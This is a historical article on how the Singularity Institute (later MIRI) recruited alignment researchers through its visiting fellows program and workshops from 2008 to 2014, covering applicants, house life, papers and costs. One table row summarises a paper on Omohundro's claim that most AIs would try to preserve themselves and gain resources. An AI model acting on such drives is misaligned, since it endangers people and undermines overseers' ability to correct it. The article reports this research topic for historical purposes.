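# The Singularity Institute's visiting fellows and MIRI's research workshops as a way of hiring alignment researchers, 2008–2014

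## What the Singularity Institute was trying to hire for

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that wanted any machines more intelligent than people to be good for people. Between 2008 and 2014 it looked for researchers first by housing volunteers, as summer interns in 2008 and as visiting fellows from 2009, and then, from November 2012, by holding week-long mathematics workshops. It took its current name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013. Its research was a precursor of what people now call alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In 2008 hardly anyone did such work for a living, so an employer had to find and largely train its own candidates.

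### The institute in 2008

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and from 2006 it held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. Tyler Emerson was executive director from March 2004 until early 2009. Michael Vassar introduced himself as president in February 2009 and held the post until 2012. Yudkowsky supplied most of the ideas. According to a short biography in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he was a research fellow whose subjects were Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement (a machine's repeated redesign of itself).

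Few people worked on the research with him. As late as 2011, a defender of the institute conceded that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of it, with a smaller part done by Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford student who worked with him in the summers. The institute did have a director of research from September 2007, Ben Goertzel, but he worked mainly on OpenCog, a separate software project that began in July 2008. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists them separately from the institute's own summer interns, who started in June.

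The institute was short of money. Over the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000, and five years later Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, matched them up to $125,000. In November 2009 the institute discovered that it had lost $118,803 to theft, in a case involving a former contractor. The loss was about as much as the matching donors would give in one of these drives. These figures don't establish an annual budget, but they suggest that the institute operated on hundreds of thousands of dollars. It could afford to host volunteers, but probably not to pay a staff of researchers.

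### Friendly AI

The institute's early writings focus on "seed AI", a program that understands its own code well enough to improve it. According to the *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, such a program could improve itself repeatedly, becoming smarter within its original purpose. The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people as it changes.

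Yudkowsky gives an informal argument for why a machine that modifies itself would keep its goals. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he knows what it does and does not want people to die. By the same reasoning, a machine that judges each change to itself by its present goals should refuse any change that would corrupt them. If its builders get the goals right in the first version, later versions ought to inherit them.

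Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not turn this into a proof. In the standard mathematics of choice, an agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the best total. He said this mathematics goes into infinite loops when the agent considers rewriting the part of itself that does the considering. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a proof system can prove about its own proofs, made the problem worse. He therefore needed a mathematical theory of decision for agents that modify themselves before any software could be written. Yudkowsky still meant to finish the theory, implement it and run the result, so the people he hoped to find would eventually build the machine as well as develop the theory.

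### From readers to a research team

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first scheme, *The Plan to Singularity*, dates from January 2000. By September of that year he had declared large parts of it obsolete, because he had come to think that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed and that a private research team could design it. He kept the older strategies in the document as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. On a small private team, the choice of each person matters a great deal.

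In April 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism and superintelligent AI, that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent.

Writing about rationality was a roundabout way for Yudkowsky to recruit programmers. He later explained that he had spent a few years trying to get other people involved and had got nowhere, because the case for working on AI rests on ideas most people haven't encountered. One is scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about a great many. Someone who has never noticed this in himself will give to a charity for sick kittens before he gives to AI research. So Yudkowsky went back to teach the basics in the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. He published them first on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist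 Robin Hanson had started in 2006, and then on LessWrong, completing them in April 2009. In 2010 he began to publish a Harry Potter novel on the same themes in instalments.

The institute hoped to find the few readers with unusual mathematical ability in this large audience. Yudkowsky judged that the institute had been growing faster and "attracting more interesting people" since he began explaining the basics. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* partly supports him. It records that many visiting fellows had first come across the institute through LessWrong, but gives no number. The writing also brought in money, as at least four of the major donors of 2013 had first come across the institute through the Harry Potter story.

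The institute then tried to bring the readers together in one place. The *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, posted on LessWrong in 2009, invited them to join the institute's projects, learn, discuss strategy and "consider long term life paths". The projects included decision theory research, work on the LessWrong wiki and popular videos about AI risk, so many people who could never have proved a theorem about self-modifying agents could have been useful there.

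The last step was to assemble the team, and the standard for joining was very high. Years before, Yudkowsky had written a guide for hopefuls, *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, whose title still describes the job as programming. LessWrong readers later suspected that the guide was at least partly out of date. In 2009 he remarked that Math Olympiad results would get his attention. In an exchange on LessWrong he also listed the programming olympiads, young superstars of other kinds, older ones with experience, and as much variety of genius as he could "pack into a very small group". "The professional skills I need don't exist," he wrote, so he looked for evidence of talent and of how fast a person learned. One person at the institute expected that, with continued support, it could hire as many of the right programmers as it could find and fit into a research effort, which would make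 money the lesser constraint.

A doctoral student who knew the programming olympiad doubted that the olympiad was a good filter. He argued that contestants solve small problems quickly, while research requires building up a body of work, seeing analogies between theories, and guessing which direction will produce results. He suggested recruiting at Google as well. Yudkowsky had given this objection some support himself, since he guessed that 95 per cent of the difficulty in his subject lay in working out which theorem was true and worth proving. Olympiad contestants don't have to do that, because the problems are chosen for them.

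There is a reply in Yudkowsky's account of his work with Herreshoff. Herreshoff had trained for mathematics competitions, and Yudkowsky had seen him prove in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. Yudkowsky would look at the end of one of Herreshoff's long derivations and say it was wrong, and he was right about half the time. If Yudkowsky already had the taste to choose which theorems to aim for, it made sense to look for a medallist with the technique to prove them. But he also suspected that he would have to get better at proofs before he could make that choice. The plan also relied heavily on one man's taste, and it was a poor way to find researchers who could set their own direction.

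The institute also had limited reach. When the student proposed talks at the training camps that countries hold for their olympiad teams, someone replied for the institute that invitations were easier to get through former campers. The institute knew some from the American mathematics and computing camps but, as far as the respondent was aware, none from any other country or subject.

### Why the university route looked closed

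Universities normally do much of this sorting for a young field. Students take courses, the good ones write dissertations, and employers read the dissertations. Friendly AI had no courses and no posts. Yudkowsky wrote that no curriculum had prepared a pool of researchers to make progress on it, since the subject drew on probability theory, information theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. He also cited the "ten-year rule", a finding from studies of musicians, mathematicians and tennis players that nobody reaches outstanding performance without about a decade of effort. If the rule holds for Friendly AI, people who wait until the need is urgent will start too late.

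He also thought that academic careers steered people away from such problems. Working on an important and confusing question does not give a researcher an 80 per cent chance of another publication in the next three months, and he believed that most people reject it for that reason before they have considered it. He said that people in Silicon Valley still respect a founder whose company fails, but he saw no comparable respect in universities for a researcher who fails to solve a risky problem.

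A mathematician considering a move to the institute would also have found little to read besides a great many blog posts. The biography in Cato Unbound credits Yudkowsky with *Creating Friendly AI*, from 2001, and two chapters in a 2008 Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks. The reviewer at GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, likewise knew the subject only from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the matter off, but he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for a donor.

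Academics disagreed about the quality of the institute's research. In a 2011 argument on LessWrong, a critic claimed that essentially no academics believed it was high. The defender who had conceded how much of the work was Yudkowsky's replied that the philosopher David Chalmers had called the decision theory work a major advance, though Chalmers was frustrated that the institute had not done more to present it to academic philosophers. The defender added that Nick Bostrom and a few others had found the institute's work helpful to their own. These are second-hand reports of private opinions, and the defender acknowledged that such people were a minority and that nobody on the staff had a doctorate.

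The same defender blamed trouble with recruiting and a policy of secrecy. Yudkowsky had spent several years on his blogs and his book, partly to recruit a team, and he was reluctant to release work that he thought might help someone build a general AI. The institute therefore had little research to show the researchers it wanted to attract, and it withheld some of that, so it had itself helped to close off recruitment through universities. The 2009 call for fellows did include a remedy among its projects, which was to write papers for journals and conferences "to seed academic literatures" on AI risk.

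### The two programs and the funnel

The main dates are these:

- June 2008: the institute starts its summer intern program.
- February 2009: Yudkowsky opens LessWrong, and Vassar takes over as president.
- 2009: the visiting fellows program begins. A further call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, also appeared on LessWrong.
- 11–18 November 2012: the institute holds the first of its seven Workshops on Logic, Probability, and Reflection.
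- 30 January 2013: the Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- May 2014: MIRI holds the seventh workshop.

Recruiters call an arrangement like this a hiring funnel, a sequence of stages with fewer people at each. The stages here are readers, who follow Yudkowsky's essays or LessWrong; applicants, who ask to take part; participants, who come as interns, visiting fellows or workshop guests; and employees, who join the research staff. Conversion is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. If forty people took part and two joined the staff (invented numbers), conversion from participant to employee would be 5 per cent. Nobody can calculate conversion from reader to applicant precisely, because a public website has no list of its readers.

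Retention is the share of participants who work on alignment at a stated later date, whoever pays them. It can be much higher than conversion, since a former fellow may do that work at a university or a company.

Judging the fellowships and workshops requires knowing who took part, what research they produced, and who stayed. How good those results look depends on what the institute wanted, which changed over time. Its purpose in 2000 was to create a Friendly AI, and for that the programs needed to bring a handful of exceptional people onto one team. In 2010 the institute rewrote its mission to include support for novel research and "the creation of a research community". A fellow who left to work on the problem elsewhere contributed to that community, though not to the team.

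Retention can also include people who would have ended up in the field without a summer at the institute. LessWrong had already persuaded some of its readers that AI was the most important problem they could work on, and any of them who spent a summer there and are still in the field in 2026 count as retained.

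## How the visiting fellows program ran and who came

The visiting fellows program grew out of the internships of summer 2008. Very little about that summer is public, and even the number of interns is unknown. Two of them later mentioned it on LessWrong. One had also dropped in on the 2009 program several times and still drew on ideas from both summers when writing. The other had spent both summers with the institute and agreed wholeheartedly with a colleague who said that it felt like learning to think. Both liked it enough to come back, so they are a poor guide to what the other interns thought.

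### From a summer project to a year-round house

The institute began looking for a second group in the spring of 2009, with a LessWrong post called *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*. LessWrong had banned discussion of AI until after April, but it exempted this post because students would soon be deciding how to spend their summer. The institute was still "seeing who's out there", and a summer project was likely but not certain. People who came might work on forecasts of AI, write academic papers about its risks or test courses in rationality. They would spend the summer in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some possibility of staying on.

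In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers came to share a big house in Santa Clara. Anna Salamon, who worked for the institute and handled the applications, described that summer in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009), her announcement of the successor program at the start of December. She was now admitting people on a rolling basis, so they could arrive at any time of year. In March 2010 she added a note that applications were still open, both for the summer and in general.

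By late May 2010 the institute had posted a last-minute call for summer fellows, who would also help at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August. The house was by then something of a social centre for nearby LessWrong readers, and in September the fellows held a meetup there for Yudkowsky's birthday. The institute also asked on LessWrong for volunteers with skills outside its "usual cluster" to come and teach those skills to the fellows.

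In autumn 2010 the institute said it was moving the program to a larger, more permanent place in Berkeley. November would be the last month in the Santa Clara house, but nothing about the new place was final. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house*, a traveller asked LessWrong in January 2011 where the fellows now lived. Someone replied that the program had temporary arrangements before moving somewhere more permanent, and that visitors should contact Jasen Murray, who had taken over from Salamon. In February the institute was still considering better living and working space, according to Karnofsky (2011), who interviewed Murray and others for GiveWell. The program closed at the end of March, so the fellows may never have had a permanent place in Berkeley.

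### How people applied

People applied by emailing Salamon. In 2009 she asked them to explain why they were interested, what skills they would bring and what evidence they had of those skills. They could also include project ideas. If the email looked promising, she could ask for more information. By summer 2010, a résumé and a few sentences were enough to start an application.

The spring 2009 post required only that applicants be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The institute then listed eight desirable traits, any one of which was enough, starting with "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". It mostly wanted older people with past successes, but would give special consideration to promising young people.

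By December the list had grown to fourteen traits. Management experience now came first, and brilliance at mathematics or philosophy had dropped to fourth. Salamon had added extraversion, legal training, web design and "cognitive diversity", by which she meant any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that would help a person notice what the others had missed. In the summer 2010 call she listed a tendency to win mathematics competitions among many other traits, including start-up experience, a gift for creating community and "an open heart".

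Salamon's criteria were reasonable for people who would share a house and help run a small charity, but a volunteer could meet them without the technical talent Yudkowsky wanted for his research team. Yudkowsky also didn't choose the fellows himself. A LessWrong writer who stayed for two weeks in 2010 reported that Yudkowsky had no involvement in the program and probably didn't know the writer had been there. The program therefore let in a wide range of people, and the institute could only identify the mathematicians among them after they arrived.

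Salamon urged people to apply even when in doubt: "Let us be the one to say 'no.'" She wrote that more than one brilliant and capable person had failed to contact the institute for fear of not being good enough. An extra email takes a moment to read, she reasoned, while missing a capable applicant is a serious loss. She also invited people who could only help later, or in some other way, to get in touch, because she wanted to know who they were. When an 18-year-old high school dropout asked which skills to develop, she asked him to write to her as well. In her experience, people made much better decisions about reducing these risks when they talked those decisions over with someone.

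Some evidence supports her view of the timid applicant. Henrik Jonsson, a software developer who joined the 2009 summer program, had worried beforehand that he was nowhere near talented enough. Another intern from that summer, who had similar doubts, later returned as a volunteer. One reader blamed the institute for the problem, pointing to *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*, Yudkowsky's guide for hopefuls. The reader complained that the guide spent pages explaining that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, then said the project would probably use Java, an ordinary commercial programming language.

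Nineteen people emailed within about two days of the December 2009 call. The following summer, eight readers commented under the post *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* that they had sent their emails, and other readers gave them karma, the forum's points for good comments. One of the eight admitted to commenting for the karma.

The calls and the residents' accounts don't give the total number of applicants for any round, or the number that Salamon turned away. Comparing the 19 emails with the 15 people in the Santa Clara house doesn't show what share of applicants took part, because the 15 had come the summer before and the 19 emails were only the first replies to a later call.

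### Terms and length of stay

The institute paid for room and board, and for airfare if a fellow needed it, but provided no other stipend. Stays ran from a week to three months under the summer 2010 terms, though some people remained much longer.

These terms suited students and people between jobs. One reader of the December call wrote that a month without salary would be hard to manage, and another did not expect to have enough free time until a year and a half later. Jonsson avoided the problem by using his holiday from work. An engineer with a mortgage and two weeks of leave could not easily have done the same.

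Karnofsky recorded that by early 2011 Murray and two researchers, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, while everyone else received only room and board. Elsewhere in his notes, he wrote that all the fellows received the $1,500. The first version is probably right, because it is more specific and fits the terms in the calls.

### Who came

The institute published biographies of its 2009 summer fellows, and Salamon linked to them in the summer 2010 call. Mike Blume's biography survives in the online diary of Kaj Sotala, a later fellow, who quoted it when he interviewed Blume. The other names below come from what residents wrote about themselves and each other.

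| Person | Background | Time with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Blume | Doctoral student in experimental particle physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara | Arrived summer 2009, still there in May 2010 |
| Henrik Jonsson | Software developer in Sweden | Five weeks in summer 2009 |
| Steven Kaas | Unclear | Worked on a paper with Blume in summer 2009 |
| Andrew Hay | Unclear | Worked on the same paper |
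| Nick Tarleton | LessWrong writer | Worked on papers with Jonsson in summer 2009; at the house during part of 2010 |
| Justin (no surname given) | Unclear | At the house when Blume arrived in 2009 |
| Kaj Sotala | LessWrong writer | From early April 2010, for at least 47 days |
| Louie Helm | Unclear | Took over some of the computer administration in spring 2010 |
| "Alicorn" | LessWrong writer, who used the pseudonym in the house too | Part of 2010 |
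| Thomas Colthurst | Mostly an outsider to AI, by his own account | One month in summer 2010 |

Four of these ten people were certainly in the program. Sotala and Colthurst called themselves visiting fellows, Jonsson said he took part in the summer program, and Blume had an entry among the biographies. The other six are mentioned only in passing, in accounts that place them in the house or working with its residents but don't describe their position. The table leaves out Salamon and Murray, who ran the program, and people such as de Blanc, Rayhawk and Carl Shulman, whose work the institute described in 2011 as part of its own research and publishing.

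Even if all six belong, the table covers only six of the fifteen people from summer 2009. The number missing from the period after that is harder to estimate because the calls don't give a headcount. At least one more visitor, the LessWrong writer who stayed for two weeks, described the house. The table also favours people who wrote in public, so a mathematician who came for a fortnight and never posted about it would not be on it.

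### Life in the house

Blume gave the fullest account of how a reader became a resident, which he told to Kaj Sotala in May 2010 (*Travel diary, days 38-47*). He had found Yudkowsky's essays through Reddit. He still called himself a Christian then, and the essays made him very uncomfortable because they convinced him that he already knew the answer to a question he had been putting off. He started posting on LessWrong and became one of its more highly ranked authors.

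Then Salamon and Rayhawk passed through Santa Barbara, and she proposed a meetup for local readers. The next day she talked with Blume about existential risk. With billions of lives at stake, she argued, a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome is worth as much as saving millions of people for certain. Blume asked his physics department for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara. By the time of the interview he had given up the doctorate. Counting replies to the calls could easily leave out a recruit like him, who was persuaded to come by a conversation with Salamon.

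He then spent most of a year working out how he could be useful. Over the summer he helped Kaas and Hay with a paper, which taught him some economics and mathematical modelling, but he concluded that others were much more productive at writing papers. He took over the house's technical support instead, setting up a private copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss projects and a network connection for people working elsewhere. When that was mostly done, he decided that the institute could always use money. He estimated that with a steady software job he could pay for the food and housing of two or three full-time interns.

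Blume was working for Rolf Nelson's start-up, Honest AI, to get the experience for such a job. It was a website that collected the best arguments for and against popular science books, using excerpts from published reviews. Blume and Nelson worked on it on their laptops in the sunroom.

Blume liked living with so many people. Sometimes nobody did the dishes, but there was good conversation at all hours, and he enjoyed cooking a pot of food to feed ten people for a night. When he arrived, the household had one car, a manual that only Salamon could drive, so he got his driving licence at 24 to help.

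Fellows could do more or less whatever they wanted, which Kaj Sotala found hard at first but came to prefer. That spring the residents started using a points system to indicate which projects were likely to be most valuable, though they still chose their own. Blume wanted the program to get better at making people disciplined and productive, which he had struggled with himself.

Jonsson's five weeks in 2009 were just as varied. He worked on the website for the Singularity Summit and on The Uncertain Future, a web tool that takes a person's probabilities for various events and calculates what they imply about the arrival of advanced AI. He wrote with Shulman and Tarleton, read a huge number of papers and books, played games, took trips to San Francisco and talked about strange decision theories. He thought his advantage was that he could stay focused on a project.

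After his month at the institute, Thomas Colthurst described it as a start-up think tank with little money and few permanent staff. He spent much of his time on whatever needed doing that day, such as teaching someone to program in C, helping to write an application to the National Science Foundation, proofreading, and helping to prepare the Summit. He also drafted a paper of his own. During the month he came to see AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent, as a fundamental advance. He also came to think that climate models mattered chiefly for working out whether a small nuclear war could ruin harvests around the world for a decade.

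The LessWrong writer who came for two weeks compared the visit to a long meetup. He did rationality exercises and wrote a post for the forum, in a house where people considered these worthwhile. He planned to succeed in the fields he most enjoyed and give some of what he earned to reducing existential risk, rather than become a researcher. He valued the visit partly because he was now "in the network".

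Yudkowsky had no part in running the program, but he sometimes came by. One Monday in 2010 he asked the residents for help with his book on rationality. He had written the original essays quickly because readers responded to each one. Without those responses the book was going very slowly, so he wanted to see whether having people watch him write would help. It helped somewhat. He invited Sotala to his home that Wednesday and beat his previous record for words written in a day.

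All these writers enjoyed their stays, but several posted their accounts under the institute's own calls for applicants, where an unhappy fellow might have kept quiet, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about the average stay. Their descriptions of the work are more reliable, since they had little reason to invent proofreading and network maintenance. A fellow could be very useful in the house without giving anyone a reason to find out whether he could prove a theorem. Blume thought the program's purpose was to make people more capable and start a community that would keep working on the problem. Vassar, the institute's president, compared the house to a university.

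### The dispute over recruiting from LessWrong

In a comment on the December 2009 call, a reader asked why the institute was looking for people on LessWrong, which the reader considered a mostly amateur talent pool. The reader argued that if the institute wanted to create a Friendly AI before anyone built a dangerous one, it should be gathering engineers from Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency. It also seemed backwards to the reader to spend so much time on the risks and benefits of a machine that nobody had started to build.

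Yudkowsky answered that the institute was not ready for engineers. He said that writing code is easy and the hard part is knowing which code to write. He could not write a Friendly AI himself because he had no design, he said, and five years of programming would only confirm that. Goertzel and Peter Voss ran projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about any subject as people do, but Yudkowsky thought that AGI and Friendly AI were "not on the same planet" as problems.

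Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, defended the institute along the same lines. He argued that if the critic denied any difference between AGI and Friendly AI, he had to argue for that directly, and could not expect people who believed in the difference to act as if it did not exist. Nesov answered the complaint that the institute had nothing impressive to show by saying that nobody else had anything on this problem either. He said that anyone who thought the institute was doing badly should suggest an improvement, such as a new team with a better chance of success.

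These replies are good reasons not to hire a hundred programmers and tell them to start, but they are a much weaker defence of the talent pool. If the hard part was working out a theory, the institute needed people who were good at theory, and some of them worked at Google and IBM. The best argument for LessWrong came from Wei Dai, a reader with a well-cited design in cryptography. For years he had found hardly anyone to talk to about decision theory or anthropic reasoning (how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer), but both were now popular on the forum because its readers thought human survival might depend on them. An employer who needed people with those interests could reasonably look there first, whatever jobs those people had.

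Yudkowsky had said that finishing the rationality book mattered more than writing up his mathematics "with impressive Greek symbols" for publication. A reader then objected that a few high-quality technical papers would do much more than the book to attract one-in-a-million talent, because they would reach people who could already do the work, even though the book would bring in more readers.

Nesov regarded formal publication as a bureaucratic formality in funding and hiring. Dai partly agreed. He had posted his own cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his home page, and it had still received more than eighty citations. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to ignore status altogether. Dai could ignore it because he needed no outside money, while the institute depended on donors. Most of them could not judge work on decision theory, so they had to rely on the opinions of people who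 could.

Dai's other objection concerned timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its reasoning. Yudkowsky had posted an outline of the theory. He said that Dai and some others had understood it, and that any philosophically competent person who had read the right books could reconstruct the rest. Dai replied that he understood it only intuitively, well enough to get research ideas but not to look for flaws. He added that if the theory contained a mistake, someone trying to rebuild it from the outline would get stuck and could not tell whether the fault was theirs or Yudkowsky's. Unless they were highly motivated and had great trust in him, they would give up and work on something else.

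Publishing outlines instead of full papers was a serious problem for recruitment. A sceptical mathematician can test a full paper and become interested by finding something wrong with it, but an outline mainly holds the attention of people who already believe there is something worth finding. In 2009 most of those people were on LessWrong, so the institute became more dependent on the forum for candidates.

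By February 2011, the institute had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. Yudkowsky was still writing about rationality, now in two books, but Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the group's ideas academically. The staff told Karnofsky that they wanted the prestige and the contact with other researchers that would come from publishing. Yudkowsky planned to attend a conference on artificial general intelligence that year, hoping to make the connections he would need to build a Friendly AI team.

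## What the fellows produced and why the program ended

By 2009, the institute was listing academic papers among the projects in its calls for fellows. Over the next two years, fellows and the staff working with them produced a forecasting website and a few conference papers. The institute also promised donors a set of papers during a fundraising drive, most of which were late. It closed the program in spring 2011.

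### The Uncertain Future

The website was The Uncertain Future, which Jonsson had worked on in the summer of 2009. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the project began in 2008 and the site opened in October 2009. The institute released the site's code to the public in February 2011.

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented the design at a European conference on computing and philosophy that July. A later edition of the paper labels Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson as visiting fellows, and the other three authors, Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Michael Anissimov, as the institute's own people. That edition carries the name MIRI, so the labels date from 2013 or later and may not match the positions people held in 2009.

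The paper argued that AI forecasters usually tell one story. People, even experts, give too much credence to a specific future that they can picture easily. Simply extending a trend, such as the falling price of computing, has a different problem, because the conditions behind the trend may change.

The site therefore asked users separate questions, including how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, how much computation it would take to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or similar disruption was. Users answered each one by drawing a probability distribution on the screen, spreading their belief over a range of values. Experts' views appeared alongside, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could adopt theirs.

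A continuous-time Bayes net then combined the answers. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it influences. In the continuous-time kind, a quantity can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of the quantities that point to it. If the rate is *q* per year, the probability of a change during a short period of *t* years is roughly *q* × *t*. In such a model, a war could lower the rate at which computers improve, which could in turn delay AI. The designers fixed the arrows in advance, and the user or the experts supplied the numbers.

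Many users found that they had given less than a 50 per cent chance to the future they considered most likely. For example, if someone gives three independent events a 70 per cent chance each, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The site could also help two people who disagreed about AI find the belief that divided them.

Rayhawk and colleagues described the site as an early trial with many simplifications, and its forecasts could be no better than the beliefs that went into them. It was still a sensible project for a house full of volunteers, since it needed web programmers and people willing to read the forecasting literature, and did not require solving Yudkowsky's problem of how an agent can rewrite itself and keep its goals.

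### The conference papers

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, wrote many of the papers. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists five from 2009 and 2010, two of them with Jonsson and Tarleton. The table adds the paper on The Uncertain Future.

| Paper | Venue | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* | European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, July 2009 | McCabe and Nelson (fellows); Rayhawk, Salamon and Anissimov (staff) | The design of The Uncertain Future |
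| *Which Consequentialism?* | Asia-Pacific conference on computing and philosophy, 2009 | Jonsson (fellow); Tarleton (position unclear); Shulman (staff) | How theories that judge acts by their results differ over what a machine should do |
| *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* | The same Asia-Pacific conference, 2009 | Jonsson (fellow); Tarleton (position unclear); Shulman (staff) | Machine ethics when the machines are far more capable than people |
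| *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* | European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, July 2009 | Shulman (staff) | Arms control applied to a race to build self-improving AI |
| *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* | The institute, 2010 | Shulman (staff) | Steve Omohundro's claim that most AIs would try to preserve themselves and gain resources, and the danger this poses to people |
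| *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* | European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, 2010 | Shulman (staff); Anders Sandberg (Oxford) | What happens if powerful enough computers exist before anyone knows how to program an AI |

Fellows share credit with staff for three of these six papers. The list is incomplete. At the European conference in 2010, for instance, Kaj Sotala presented his own paper on the ways an AI could come to threaten civilisation. But the table suggests that fellows usually published by joining a project that someone at the institute was leading.

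Peter de Blanc, whom the institute counted as a research fellow, a staff position, did more mathematical work. In 2009 he studied an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and judges plans by their expected value, the sum of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. He proved that, under certain assumptions, this sum does not converge if there is no upper limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Some hypotheses are short enough to keep a fair amount of probability but involve payoffs that grow faster than the probabilities fall. In 2011 he wrote about an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, and which then replaces that model with a better one that doesn't contain them.

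In February 2011, de Blanc told Karnofsky, directly or through colleagues, that he was aiming for a paper or two at that summer's conference on artificial general intelligence. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, added that de Blanc had submitted a paper and that he and Rayhawk were preparing demonstrations. Both had previously been surveying the literature on the subject.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 critique, a former participant recalled that the residents' points system mainly rewarded writing conference papers and earning karma on LessWrong. Cleaning the house and giving people lifts also earned points, but other administrative work did not. Another commenter remembered that the program's main purpose was to sort people into useful roles, including managing the institute. The former participant replied that nobody had mentioned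 this at the time, and that a volunteer who offered to help run the institute was told they were "too competent" for it.

### What the 2010 challenge promised

In December 2009 the institute asked donors to fund specific research projects. Five sponsors put up $100,000 to match donations until the end of February. In *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), the institute said donors could choose which proposal to support, and that it would publicly commit itself to any fully funded proposal. It also said the money available for skilled staff and visiting fellows limited how much work it could do.

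The blog post *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009) includes one of the budgets, for a paper on anthropic reasoning. The institute normally allowed 1.25 months of one person's time for a conference paper. It multiplied this by 1.5 because the subject was broad, giving about 1.9 months. At $2,400 a month, the researcher's time came to $4,560, and travel and conference fees brought the total to $5,960.

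The drive reached its $100,000 target, but donors gave $78,455 of that to the general fund, according to a tally in *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge*. That left about $21,500 for specific projects. Shulman later said that donors had fully funded only two of the papers, because most people weren't interested in choosing projects.

In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked what had happened to the papers, and Shulman went through the list. The institute had funded two of the projects before the challenge began.

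| Project | State in 2011 |
|---|---|
| The coherence of human goals | Led to a paper at a 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence |
| Software minds and economic growth | Led to a paper at the 2010 European conference; still under development for a journal |
| Containing a superintelligence | A conference accepted the paper and was then cancelled; the authors were looking for another venue |
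| Collective action problems and AI risk | Led to a submission to an edited book on the singularity |
| Brain emulation and artificial general intelligence | Late; Shulman and Sandberg had given talks and submitted a paper to a journal |
| Philanthropy and AI risk | An outside author never delivered; a second author had not finished |
| Two papers for a special issue of *Minds and Machines* | In limbo after the journal cancelled the issue |

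More than a year after the drive, two of the eight papers had reached a conference and none had appeared in a journal. Three of the failures were due to cancellations that nobody at the institute could have prevented. Outside the challenge, Yudkowsky had written a paper with Nick Bostrom on the ethics of AI, and Shulman had written one with Bostrom on what evolution implies about how hard it is to build AI.

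Shulman nevertheless blamed the institute's planning. He wrote that there had been a "substantial planning fallacy" about how easily skilled people would make progress on the papers "via the Visiting Fellows program and other means". The planning fallacy is the common tendency to expect a project to take less time than similar projects have taken. He added that the institute had failed badly to deliver the progress reports it had planned for donors.

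His judgement deserves a good deal of weight because he was describing his own employer and knew the papers well. He did not put all the blame on the fellows, since he also mentioned "other means", and the author who never delivered came from outside. But his judgement undermines the budgets' assumption that the institute could pay for 1.9 months of a skilled person's time and receive a paper. The institute had the money, but few people who could finish a paper without a great deal of help.

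### What the program cost

The best figures for the program come from the February 2011 interview with GiveWell, in which the staff told Karnofsky that the program cost about $15,000 a month. That is $180,000 a year, or 36 per cent of the roughly $500,000 that the institute spent annually. The institute's whole salaried staff, four full-time employees, earned about $226,000 in total, so the program cost about four-fifths as much.

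Stipends for Murray, de Blanc and Rayhawk made up only $4,500 of the roughly $15,000 monthly cost. The remaining $10,500 or so went mostly on room and board, if the staff's description of the terms was complete. These are rough figures from a conversation, and the annual cost assumes that the program spent as much in other months as at the start of 2011.

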